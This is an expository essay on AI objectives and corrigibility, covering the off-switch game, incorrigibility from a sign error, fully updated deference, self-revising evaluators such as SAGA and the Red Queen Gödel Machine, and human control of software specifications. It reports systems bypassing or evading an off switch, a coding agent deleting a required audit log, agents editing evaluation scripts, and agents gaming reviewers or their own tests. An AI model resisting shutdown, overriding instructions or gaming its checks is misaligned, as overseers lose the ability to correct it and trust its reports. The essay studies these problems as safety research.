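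They tested this on simulated maps by counting the runs in which the robot touched lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. The cautious robot touched lava in fewer runs than one that took the reward literally, even when neither robot had a label for lava and both received only 50 raw numbers describing each square. When Alice's reward depended on a classifier that could identify only dirt, grass and target, every method did worse, partly because the classifier sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

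In another version the designer's reward could be gamed. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor read some squares as the target while the other read them as grass. The literal robot went to those squares if its reward relied on the sensor that read them as the target. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the boat race, where points and winning went together until an agent found a way to score points without winning. A boat that treated both as possible meanings of the score would have had a reason to leave the lagoon.

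A robot this cautious would avoid every unfamiliar square, even one containing a pot of gold. A coding agent built this way might refuse to touch anything the tests don't mention, and in most projects the tests leave out a lot. The method also fails if the true preferences are not among the reward functions the robot considers. Its inventors expected the robot's uncertainty to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer.

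### The off-switch game

A system that is uncertain what people want may also have a reason to let them stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing any human control. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the person but doesn't know exactly what the action is worth to her.

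If the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A person who never misjudges will allow the good action and block the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone. This would be true even if the good outcome had a probability of 0.99, because deferring avoids the loss from a bad action without giving up the gain from a good one.

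Now suppose the person misjudges with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. She allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

Deferring is worth more than 4 only while e is below one third. It is worth 6.8 if the person is wrong 10% of the time, but only 3.2 if she is wrong 40% of the time, in which case the robot does better by ignoring her.

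A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by deferring. If it knows the action is worth +10, acting gives 10 and deferring gives 10(1 − e), which is the same if the person never errs and less otherwise. If it knows the action is worth −20, switching itself off gives 0 and deferring gives −20e. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, for a robot that is certain, deferring is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational.

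The robot gains from deferring only if the person's decision carries information about what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random 30% of the time, deferring would be worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, compared with 4 for acting without deferring, and the robot would have as much reason to disable the switch as to prevent any other random shutdown.

People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which a fixed error rate ignores. The off-switch paper therefore also considers a person who allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5, she allows the good action in the example about 88% of the time and the bad one less than 2% of the time, which makes deferring worth about 7.0.

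When the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the person's permission depends on the action's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. As the variance approaches zero, only the second term remains.

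In the paper's simulations, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers should not make robots as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty reduced value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which a robot that is too sure may resist correction from a person who errs, and one that is too unsure is inefficient.

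*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) brings the model closer to machine learning. The person first communicates a preference, and the system uses it to estimate her values before deciding whether to act, do nothing or defer. The system never disables its off switch if the person is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it can leave the switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her values. The paper therefore warns against learning methods that give a single best estimate with no measure of uncertainty.

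### When the system has the wrong model

These calculations assume that the true objective is among those the system considers possible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error breaks that assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the system count the −50 as +54.

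The faulty system prefers the risky action in either case, regardless of the person's orders, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. One run in twenty therefore ends in a loss of 50, which takes 2.5 off the average. The other runs can add at most 1.9, so the average result is negative whatever the person does. An off switch doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to obey it, because it wrongly calculates that shutting down means giving up 54.

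Carey then hard-codes the system to stop when told. The person can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the system takes the risky path. The person's payoff is 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But this works only if the system can't avoid the shutdown switch. When Carey adds a way around the switch, the faulty system uses it.

Changing the reward for shutting down is not a reliable fix. If the reward is large, the system shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly offsets what the system expects to lose by shutting down, a slight gain or loss from avoiding the switch determines whether the system avoids it. Carey argues for a shutdown module small enough for engineers to verify its code, and for a system with no incentive to damage or evade that module. Safety would then not depend entirely on the system's uncertainty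 about what people want.

A system might instead try to notice that its model is wrong. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots that infer a person's preferences from her orders and disobey when they calculate that another action would suit her better. If a robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that obeys every order. Including irrelevant considerations in the model does less harm, because the robot becomes more obedient and still learns the right preferences eventually.

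To see why omissions are worse, suppose a coding agent's model of what an engineer wants includes only speed and low memory use. She tells it to keep an audit log that slows the service and fills the disk. No weighting of speed and memory makes this a good order, so the agent treats it as a mistake and removes the log. If its model had included legal record-keeping, the agent would have learned from the order that she cares about records.

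Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys and checks how well its model accounts for the orders. If the model often conflicts with a first order, it is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. In their simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results of robots whose models were missing considerations and did no lasting harm to the others. Carey replies that this check can also fail. A robot that cannot tell two actions apart may predict every order correctly and still carry out the wrong action, so it may never shut down if shutting down is one of the two.

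### When the system has learned enough

Deference in the off-switch game comes from uncertainty, and a system that learns becomes less uncertain. The example gives an idea of how quickly the incentive fades. The payoffs remain +10 and −20, and only the system's confidence changes:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Deferring pays while the person's error rate is below |
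|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 2% |

Milli and colleagues found the same tendency in their simulations. The robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

This is harmless, and even desirable, if the system's confidence is justified. But suppose the system puts the probability of a good outcome at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.5. If the person errs 10% of the time, the system calculates a value of 9.7 for acting and 8.9 for deferring, so it acts. The true values are −5 for acting and 3.5 for deferring, so the person loses 8.5 units on average, in the kind of case she wanted an off switch for.

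Critics call the general problem "fully updated deference". *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute between MIRI, the research organisation associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Russell's group at Berkeley. It gives the example of an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and may take a sincere interest in what people say about it, but it is certain that it should make paperclips.

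The critics add that a system may prefer to stay switched on even before it has learned everything about what people want. If it expects to learn this by watching them, it may keep watching and then act on what it learns. Shutting down would leave people to pursue their preferences by themselves, and a very capable system may calculate that it would do this better. The off-switch paper concedes part of this point. In its model the person's decision is the only source of information, and the paper notes that a system with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide.

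Defenders of the approach reply that, with enough evidence, a system will learn what people really want if its initial beliefs gave those preferences some probability. They add that a system that has learned the preferences correctly has no need to defer. They see the problem as a system whose initial beliefs ruled out the truth, which would be dangerous under many other designs as well.

The reply is sound but concedes a lot. Many people wanted uncertainty to protect them if they failed to describe human preferences properly. It does protect them when the system's estimate is poor, but only if the range of possibilities the system considers includes the truth. Nobody knows how to write down a range that certainly does. Engineers can make a system keep some doubt permanently, but it will then defer unnecessarily when it is right.

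### When people err or see less than the system

A system that learns from people also has to allow for their mistakes. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational would conclude that she wanted to lose. To learn what she wants, it needs a realistic account of how people think, and developing one is still an open research problem.

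A system that underestimates how error-prone a person is will follow her bad orders, while one that overestimates it can dismiss any order as a mistake, including an order to stop. "The Off-Switch Game" accepts that some people should not be able to switch a system off, such as a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car. But a system that decides for itself who those people are has a lot of discretion over whose orders to stop it obeys.

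Russell also points out that preferences change with experience, so a machine might gradually steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. This would be much like tampering with a reward, except that the machine would alter a person's mind instead of a file. Treating the specification as evidence stops the system from exploiting the exact wording, but it gives the system a reason to influence whatever it uses as evidence, unless its objective rules this out.

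People can also lack information without misjudging anything. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person and a system share the same goal but know different things, and the best joint strategy sometimes has the system avoid shutdown even though the person is perfectly rational. For example, an engineer might block a change to a database because she hasn't seen that the backup finished. An agent that has seen the backup finish would get a better result for her by going ahead without asking.

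More communication never lowers the expected payoff in that model, but a limited channel can make the system defer less, so a few status messages may not keep an agent obedient. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a system in an assistance game obeys shutdown properly under four conditions. Two of them are hard for a busy engineer to meet: the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown, and the system knows everything she has observed.

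One response to difficulties like these is to build the duty to accept correction directly into the design. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent which maximises a single stream of reward cannot meet a standard list of requirements for accepting correction in every environment with an off switch, a way to tamper with its reward and a catastrophic action. The paper proposes separate reward functions in strict order of priority. The agent compares its options on safety first and uses the task reward only to choose among those that are equally safe, so finishing a task faster could not make up for disabling the off switch.

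Ranking objectives removes the dependence on uncertainty, but someone still has to specify the safety objectives. If a rule against disabling the switch defines "disabling" loosely, the agent can follow the rule and still be hard to stop. Those who favour ranked objectives accept this risk because a handful of safety rules is easier to get right than a full account of what people want. Carey's small module is based on the same reasoning.

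### Asking about unclear requirements

When a coding agent is uncertain, the most practical response is to ask a question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested asking the designer follow-up questions, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes inverse reward design as a procedure that asks the user about situations where uncertainty is high.

The value of asking a question can be calculated in much the same way as in the off-switch game. Suppose an engineer asks for a faster service, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance she means typical requests and a 30% chance she means the slowest 1%. She gains 10 if the agent works on the right reading and loses 5 if it works on the wrong one. Guessing is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, while asking is worth 10 minus what she loses by being interrupted, so the agent should ask if that loss is less than 4.5. If it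 were 98% sure she meant typical requests, guessing would be worth 9.7, and it should ask only if the loss were less than 0.3.

One clarifying question could have resolved some of the flawed tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. In the `get_annotation` task, for example, an agent that could ask what to name the function would not have needed to guess or to remember the published fix.

But the usual way of training and testing coding agents gives them little reason to ask for clarification. No engineer is available to answer, and a reply without a command ends the run. An agent that stops to ask therefore submits an unrepaired project and gets no reward, while one that guesses is sometimes right. This doesn't establish how often any particular agent asks, which also depends on its instructions and the rest of its training. To change the incentive, engineers would have to include a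 person or a simulated user in the training tasks and deduct a realistic amount of reward for each question.

An agent that asks questions before starting work achieves part of what the formal models aim for. It gets information that the specification lacked before it has built anything on a wrong reading. Asking, like deferring in the off-switch game, is more useful when the agent is unsure and the person's answer is reliable.

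But when the agent asks the engineer about requirements, she learns only which reading it was unsure about. She does not learn what it will do next, and she does not control it. An agent that asks about response times may still store the answers to her recorded requests. The robot in the off-switch game shows the person its intended action and waits for permission. The closest a coding agent can come to this is to submit a plan or a finished change that cannot take effect until she approves it, and reviewing that takes more of her time than giving a short answer.

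The agent also has to notice that something is unclear. A system with Carey's sign error has no uncertainty about the sign, and an agent that has never considered audit logs won't ask whether to keep them. A fluent language model may ask sensible questions because they were common in its training data, and then do what it would have done anyway. An engineer can test for this by giving the same agent two different answers to the same question and checking whether its work differs as expected.

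## The view that systems should revise their own objectives

People who hold this view think an agent can't always learn its objective by asking. In difficult work, an engineer often doesn't know what she means by "faster", and may find out only once the work is well under way. A measure fixed at the start is therefore partly a guess. A capable system will either exploit the mistakes in that guess or reach the top score, after which the measure can't be used to distinguish good work from better work. Supporters conclude that finding a better measure is itself a search that a machine can carry out.

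This view fits the main aim of research on self-improving agents, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes as controllable adaptation from experience with little or no human input. An agent that has to wait for people to correct the measure it optimizes can't adapt in that way.

### Searching without a target

The most radical version of the idea gives up measuring progress altogether. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described novelty search, a form of simulated evolution that rewards behaviours that differ from those it has already produced. They tested it on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. A search that used the obvious measure, how close a robot ended up to the exit, got stuck because robots scored well by driving into dead ends near the exit. To get out, a robot first had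 to move away from the exit.

Novelty search took no account of the exit when it chose which robots to breed from. It recorded where each robot finished and gave a finishing point x the score

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest finishing points of other robots, past and present. Once many robots had finished in a dead end, finishing there earned little, and the search spread into the rest of the maze. On the harder of two mazes, it found the exit in 39 of 40 runs. A search that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 of 40.

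The experiment shows that a sensible measure can be a worse guide than no measure at all. It is less clear how far this extends beyond mazes. Lehman and Stanley chose to describe a robot's behaviour by where it finished, and a maze has a limited number of places to finish, whereas a program can be new in endless useless ways. They also removed only the measure that guided the search, and a run still counted as a success only if a robot reached the exit.

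Autotelic agents (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") generate their own goals and learn to achieve them. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of this work by Cédric Colas and colleagues, defines a goal as a description paired with a function that rewards the agent for achieving it. A household robot might pair "the mug is on the shelf" with a function that checks the mug's position. An agent that invents such pairs therefore chooses both what to pursue and how its success is measured.

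The agent also has to decide which goals to practise. One common rule favours goals on which its success rate is changing fastest. Suppose the robot has gone from 94% to 95% at picking up the mug, from 10% to 30% at putting it on the shelf, and has stayed at 0% at juggling it. It will practise putting the mug on the shelf, because it has almost mastered picking it up and is making no progress at juggling.

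Autotelic agents are meant to build a broad range of skills, so it matters little which goals they choose. This makes them poorly suited to commissioned work, because an engineer who wants a faster service has no use for an agent that has taught itself to do something else. In more recent systems, people therefore set the goal and the machine revises how to measure it.

### How SAGA revises its measures

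Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) give an example from chemical engineering in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*. An agent trained by reinforcement learning designed equipment to separate an alcohol from water and was rewarded only for the purity of the products. Its designs reached high purity, but some included units that did nothing for the separation, because the reward didn't include the cost of equipment. An engineer who saw this would add a penalty for cost, run the search again and perhaps find another omission. Du and colleagues argue that scientists always work this way, and that these corrections have become the bottleneck now that machines can do the optimization between corrections.

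Their system, SAGA, automates the corrections. Scientists give it a goal in ordinary language, such as a new antibiotic that is potent, safe and possible to synthesise. They can add background, requirements, starting measures and starting candidates. SAGA then repeats a cycle with four parts:

1. The planner compares the latest results with the goal and proposes what to measure next. It gives each measure a name, a description, a direction (higher or lower is better) and, if needed, a weight.
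2. The implementer turns each proposal into a program that computes a score. It looks for suitable methods and software on the web, writes the code and tests it. If it finds no reliable way to compute a score, it tells the planner to revise the plan.
3. The optimizer searches for candidates that score well. By default, a language model proposes new candidates based on the current ones, and the best-scoring candidates go into the next round.
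4. The analyzer tracks the scores, examines individual candidates and writes a report for the planner. It can also end the run if it judges that the candidates meet the goal.

SAGA's optimizer runs many rounds on one set of measures before the system's other parts revise them. Each scored quantity, such as predicted toxicity, is a measure, although Du and colleagues call it an "objective". The scientists' goal stays the same throughout, despite SAGA's full name, Scientific Autonomous Goal-evolving Agent.

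SAGA has three modes, which differ in how much people take part. In co-pilot mode, scientists review the planner's proposed measures and the analyzer's findings in every cycle, and accept or change them. In semi-pilot mode, they comment only on the analysis, and the planner decides how to respond. For example, scientists noticed that one region of SAGA's designed proteins was predicted to be unstable, and SAGA then gave predicted stability more weight and allowed a different structure in that region. In autopilot mode, all four parts run without people.

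### Predicted activity and laboratory results

The antibiotic experiments began with measures of toxicity, novelty and activity against the bacterium *E. coli*, among others. Du and colleagues compared the full system with its optimizer running alone on fixed objectives. The optimizer raised predicted activity but lowered drug-likeness, a score for how closely a molecule's properties resemble those of existing drugs. On average, its candidates were significantly less drug-like than the full system's.

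In SAGA's autopilot mode, the analyzer detected that activity and drug-likeness were moving in opposite directions, and that the top molecules contained too many chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. The planner then added a score for metabolic stability and a filter for drug-likeness, and more of the resulting candidates passed a set of evaluations withheld from SAGA during the run. Experts later confirmed that the stability score was correct.

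This shows that a system can find and fill a gap in its measures without help, but not that it has to do so during the search. Drug-likeness is a standard check in medicinal chemistry, and a chemist who had listed it at the start might have got the same benefit. SAGA's measures also improved the results of REINVENT4, an existing molecule generator. A search with a fixed objective can therefore use better measures once a person or a system has written them, though supporters would answer that writing them is the hard part.

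Du and colleagues then synthesised SAGA's top 28 molecules and tested them on *E. coli*, with and without an agent that weakens the bacterium's outer membrane. With the agent, four of the 28 blocked more than 80% of growth at 128 micrograms per millilitre. Only one of these, compound 8, showed minimal toxicity to two human cell lines at the dose needed to stop the bacteria. It is unlike any known antibiotic, but it still needs to be more potent and better at entering bacterial cells.

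They also tested 24 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that SAGA had designed to attach to PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours evade the immune system. This let them compare the revised measure with a result from outside the computer. Three of the nanobodies bound to PD-L1. SAGA's combined score separated these three from the rest (p = 0.03), while none of the standard scores did so significantly on its own. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that a machine can improve a measure, but it is based on only three binders.

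Some of SAGA's candidates passed a laboratory test that SAGA could neither run nor change. But the laboratory results cover only SAGA's designs. Without a matching batch from the fixed-objective version, they can't show that revising the measures produced more useful molecules.

### Letting many measures vote

SAGA's planner can still choose a bad measure. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, tried to limit the damage by keeping many measures and combining their rankings. Their agents wrote programs to solve 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A solver has to set each of N variables to true or false so that they satisfy every clause in a long list, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

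The researchers wanted solvers that stay efficient as N grows. Tests at large N take a lot of computation, and a solver that is fast on 100 variables may be far too slow on 1,000. A person wrote the first measure, which fitted curves to a solver's results on smaller problems to predict how much computation it would need at N = 2,000. Language-model agents wrote 41 more measures over the whole search.

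Every measure ranks all the solvers, and the final ranking is a weighted average. The weights depend on Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings by taking the share of pairs they put in the same order and subtracting the share they put in opposite orders. The weight of measure i is proportional to

max(τ̃ᵢ, 0) × 0.9ᵃ,

where τ̃ᵢ is its median agreement with the other measures and a is its age in rounds. A five-round-old measure with a median agreement of 0.8 gets 0.8 × 0.59 ≈ 0.47, slightly less than the 0.5 for a new measure with an agreement of 0.5. A measure that mostly disagrees with the others gets no weight. Another agent reviews the measures from time to time and can raise or lower their weights.

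One case shows how the vote can improve on the human-written measure. That measure ranked a solver called design 247 second because its results on small problems followed a nearly perfect curve, although it had never run on more than 320 variables. The vote's combined ranking moved it down to 172nd. The human-written measure put design 340 only sixth, although it had solved most of its 1,810-variable test problems. At 2,560 variables, design 340 needed a median of about 655,000 steps, while the tuned starting solver had solved fewer than half of its problems after 25 million steps.

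But Zhang and colleagues also ran searches in which the human-written measure stayed fixed, and one of those produced the best solver of all, with a median of about 497,000 steps. They compared searches by the largest tested N at which a search's solvers could solve more than half of the problems:

| Measure used in the search | Largest N solved |
|---|---|
| Fixed human-written measure, run 1 | 2,560 |
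| Fixed human-written measure, run 2 | 640 |
| Evolving measures with a reviewing agent | 1,280 |
| Evolving measures without a reviewing agent | 905 |

The two runs with the same fixed measure differ by a factor of four, so single runs of the other methods are weak evidence about which is better. Zhang and colleagues claim that the vote is stable, not that it produces a faster best solver. Their claim is reasonable for the rankings, but showing that the vote also makes searches more dependable would take many more runs.

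Voting can also entrench a shared mistake. A group of 23 similar measures held 74% of the weight, and 90% after the reviewing agent's adjustments. All the machine-written measures came from the same language model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

The search was also limited by its test problems. People had chosen them, so the agents could not remove this limit by changing how they scored the results. Every problem was "planted", meaning that its makers had chosen a solution first and built the clauses around it. On a set of unplanted problems of about the same density, design 340 needed a median of 123,702 steps at N = 640, while the tuned starting solver needed only 71,061.

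### Replacing the evaluator

When the evaluator is a model, revising the measure can mean replacing that model. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this repeatedly. The original Gödel machine was a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is beneficial. Practical successors such as the Darwin Gödel Machine use scores on a fixed benchmark instead of a proof. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do too.

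The system keeps an archive of workspaces. In the software experiments, each workspace contains the code for three agents: a coder that writes patches, a reviewer that accepts or rejects them, and a meta-agent that can edit all three agents, including itself. The search alternates between having a meta-agent edit a copy of a promising workspace and testing an existing workspace on one more task.

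If reviewers changed all the time, the coders' scores would not be comparable, so the search is divided into epochs, with one reviewer frozen for each. That reviewer judges every coder's patches while the meta-agents continue developing challengers. The challengers are scored on an anchor, a set of examples with known verdicts. These verdicts are test results for code patches, past accept or reject decisions for scientific papers, and human grades for mathematical proofs.

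At the end of an epoch, the reviewer with the best anchor score takes over, and the current reviewer stays if there is a tie. To avoid promoting a reviewer that was just lucky, the search uses a cautious estimate of accuracy. For S right and F wrong verdicts, the estimate is the 5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F). A reviewer that was right 9 times out of 10 gets about 64%, so it loses to one that was right 80 times out of 100, which gets about 73%.

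Suppose a new reviewer can replace an old one only if its estimated accuracy on the anchor is at least as high, and every estimate is within η of the true accuracy. Each replacement can then lower true accuracy by at most 2η, because the old reviewer's estimate can be at most η too low and the new reviewer's at most η too high. Small losses could still add up over many replacements, which is one limit on automated approval.

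When a reviewer is replaced, the search erases every score that depended on it. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 90% of one coder's patches and its stricter successor accepts 60% of another's. Keeping both figures would favour the first coder because its reviewer was more lenient. The search keeps results from ordinary tests, which do not depend on a reviewer. The new reviewer judges old work again only when the search returns to it. When Iacob and colleagues turned off the erasure in an experiment on paper writing, outdated scores piled up, replacements stopped and the search kept returning to the same candidates.

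That experiment also shows how a fixed evaluator can stop being useful. With one unchanging reviewer, the writing agent eventually got all 75 of its validation papers accepted, although only half of the human-written papers in the data were accepted. After that, the reviewer could no longer help the search choose between writers.

### Coding and paper-writing results

DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 long software tasks, of which Iacob and colleagues held out 28 for the final test. The coder from the Red Queen search passed 23 of the 28 (82.1%), and the coder from a similar search without an evolving reviewer passed 21 (75.0%). Both used the model GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. The difference is only two tasks and comes from one search of each kind, so it could easily be chance.

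The evolving reviewer may also have contributed little. Reviewers before the final one accepted 82% to 100% of the failing patches they judged, which Iacob and colleagues say gave the search "almost no signal". The final reviewer was much better at rejecting failing patches, but it also rejected many correct ones, and the winning coder appeared before that reviewer took over. Developing a coder and a reviewer together may instead have helped by improving the code they share, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected both.

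The effect was larger in paper writing, where no test suite can provide the reward. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 21.8% of papers by the writer from the fixed-evaluator search and 40.5% of those by the best Red Queen writer. The Red Queen search used about five times as many tokens (units of text processed) to find that writer. Another Red Queen writer, found with nearly the same number of tokens as the fixed-evaluator one, reached 38.8%.

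One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search itself. Leaving that reviewer out changes the figures to 25.7% and 43.7%, so the improvement doesn't depend on it. But the remaining reviewers disagree widely, with one accepting 86% of the best writer's papers and another only 5%. No person judged the papers, so the results show that the writer became better at persuading automated reviewers, but they don't show whether the science improved.

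Replacing reviewers also made it possible to correct a bias. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted machine-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. To counter this, Iacob and colleagues collected the machine-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded its challengers for rejecting them. A challenger's score became

Q = ½p₊ + ¼p₋ + ¼r,

where p₊ and p₋ are its accuracy on the anchor's accepted and rejected papers and r is the share of the collected papers it rejects. The resulting reviewer accepted machine-written and human papers at similar rates. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, below the 88% of the fixed-evaluator search's reviewer. The new term assumes that the collected papers deserved rejection, which nobody had checked, and equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good.

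### What people kept

The main objection to this view is that a system free to choose its own measure can choose one it already satisfies. Adding a second measure to judge the first doesn't solve the problem, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because the system may then game the second one. In early trials with fewer restrictions, their agents sometimes modified the evaluation scripts.

In practice, supporters answer by limiting what the system can revise. In SAGA, scientists set the design goal, the primary measures and the range of permitted designs, such as small organic molecules or nanobodies built on a given framework. They also withheld the evaluations used to judge the final candidates. SAGA could devise only measures that a computer could calculate, so it could not redefine what counted as success in the laboratory.

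In the 3-SAT work, people fixed the research goal, the test problems, the rule for counting a problem size as solved and the roles of the agents. In the Red Queen machine, the anchor, the rule for replacing a reviewer and the scoring harness (the code that runs the tests and records the results) stayed fixed. The meta-agents could rewrite nearly everything in their workspaces, including their own instructions, but they never saw the validation results used to judge which workspaces did well.

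Earlier self-modifying programs also depended on people, though less formally. EURISKO, a program from the 1980s, could rewrite its own rules of thumb, but Ren and colleagues note that its success relied heavily on a user who interpreted its output and removed unproductive rules. An anchor replaces part of that user's work with human judgements stored in advance.

The anchor also limits what a system can gain by revising its evaluator. Iacob and colleagues point out that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, while a good one keeps them close to the judgements it already contains. To move beyond those judgements, they added the reward for rejecting machine-written papers, a part of the measure that was not based on human verdicts.

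Among the four choices that make up a piece of work, these systems divided control as follows:

| System | Goal | Measure | Tasks | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA on autopilot | People | People supply the first measures; the system adds, reweights and replaces them | The system, within a range of designs set by people | The system |
| 3-SAT search | People | People supply the first measure and the tests; the system writes and weights the other measures | The system | The system |
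| Red Queen machine | People | The system replaces reviewers; people fix the anchor and any ordinary tests | People supply the benchmark tasks; the system chooses which parts of its agents to improve | The system |

All three systems have self-set objectives, because each revises at least part of its measure, but people set the goal in every case. The experiments therefore support delegating the search for better measures as long as something outside the system's control can still show that a measure is bad. They offer no evidence about systems that choose their own goals. Du and colleagues hope that later versions will work out the range of designs themselves, for instance by deciding whether to treat a disease with a small molecule or a nanobody. Scientists would then delegate more of the choice of tasks, but they would still set the goal of curing the disease.

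## The view that people should keep control of objectives in software work

People set the goals for SAGA, the 3-SAT search and the Red Queen machine. Supporters of human control would make this a rule for software work, even when agents choose and carry out nearly all the steps. They reason that only the people who need the software know what they want from it. If an agent misunderstands what they want, the mistake can spread to everything it produces, and its own tests may not reveal the problem. They also argue that a person has to answer for the result because an agent can't.

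### Who holds the intent

When an engineer asks for a faster service, the code doesn't show whether she cares about typical requests or the slowest ones. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can confirm that a specification is correct. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes this limit using the set U of all programs in a given language that do what the user intends. A program is correct if and only if it belongs to U, but no computer can test this directly, because only the user knows what U contains. A user who can't read code can't test it either, though she can try the program and object to what it does.

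Keeping control of objectives gives people authority over the goal, but they can still choose the wrong one. As supporters of self-revised objectives point out, an engineer may not know what she wants until she sees a result. A team may also choose a goal that its users would reject, because their interests can differ. If a faster service leaks documents, for example, its customers bear most of the harm. The argument for human control therefore doesn't establish which people should have it.

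### How one misreading spreads

Suppose a shop's specification gives customers 30 days to return an item. The owner means 30 days from delivery, but the agent writes code that counts from the order date, a test that expects a refusal on day 31 and a help page that states the same rule. All three agree, and a customer whose parcel took ten days to arrive has only 20 days left to return it. A human programmer could make the same mistake, but a separate tester might have read the specification differently and noticed the conflict.

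Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, warn that automation can spread a single reading of an ambiguous requirement across code, tests and documentation. They conclude that the better AI systems become at generating software, the more people depend on correct and complete specifications written by people, which is the paradox of the title. They support this with an argument rather than a new experiment. An error in a specification does more damage when more work follows from it, but this doesn't show that a person has to write the specification.

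Some experimental evidence suggests that faults in code spread to its tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) reports that language models often repeated the faults of existing code when they wrote tests for it. Those tests caught significantly fewer faults than tests models wrote independently of the code.

Mutation testing, a common check on the strength of tests, would not help here. Engineers make small changes to a program and count how many of them cause a test to fail. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that a test suite can get a perfect score while asserting the wrong business rule. In the shop's code, changing 30 days to 31 would make a test fail, so the tests would look strong even though the code counts from the wrong day.

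### When the coder also writes the tests

An agent that understands the request can still write tests that miss its own mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. Ten coding agents worked through the chains, building each request on their own earlier code. Hidden tests checked every submission, but the agents never learned the results. They generally submitted once their own tests passed, although passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

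On average, the agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of the chains. Much of that drop would occur even if the requests were independent, because 20 independent requests with a 95% success rate would all succeed only 36% of the time. A better test is to give agents the same request with different starting code. They failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when building on an undetected mistake than when building on the developers' code. When the agents' earlier code had passed hidden tests, they did nearly as well building on it as on the developers' code.

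*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent had either left out a relevant check of what the user would experience or tested a stand-in instead. In one example, an internal routine passed the agent's test while the live service still used the old behaviour.

The obvious remedy is to have a different agent check the work. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished work was correct, the models were right only 53% of the time. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, got a better result from a verifier that started in a fresh conversation and wrote some of its tests before seeing the code. It caught 95.4% of 46 faults planted in three services, while tests by the agent that built the services caught 85.1%. The studies' results may differ because Sion and April used small services with precise specifications,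 while Cuadron and Gupta used agents' own mistakes in real projects.

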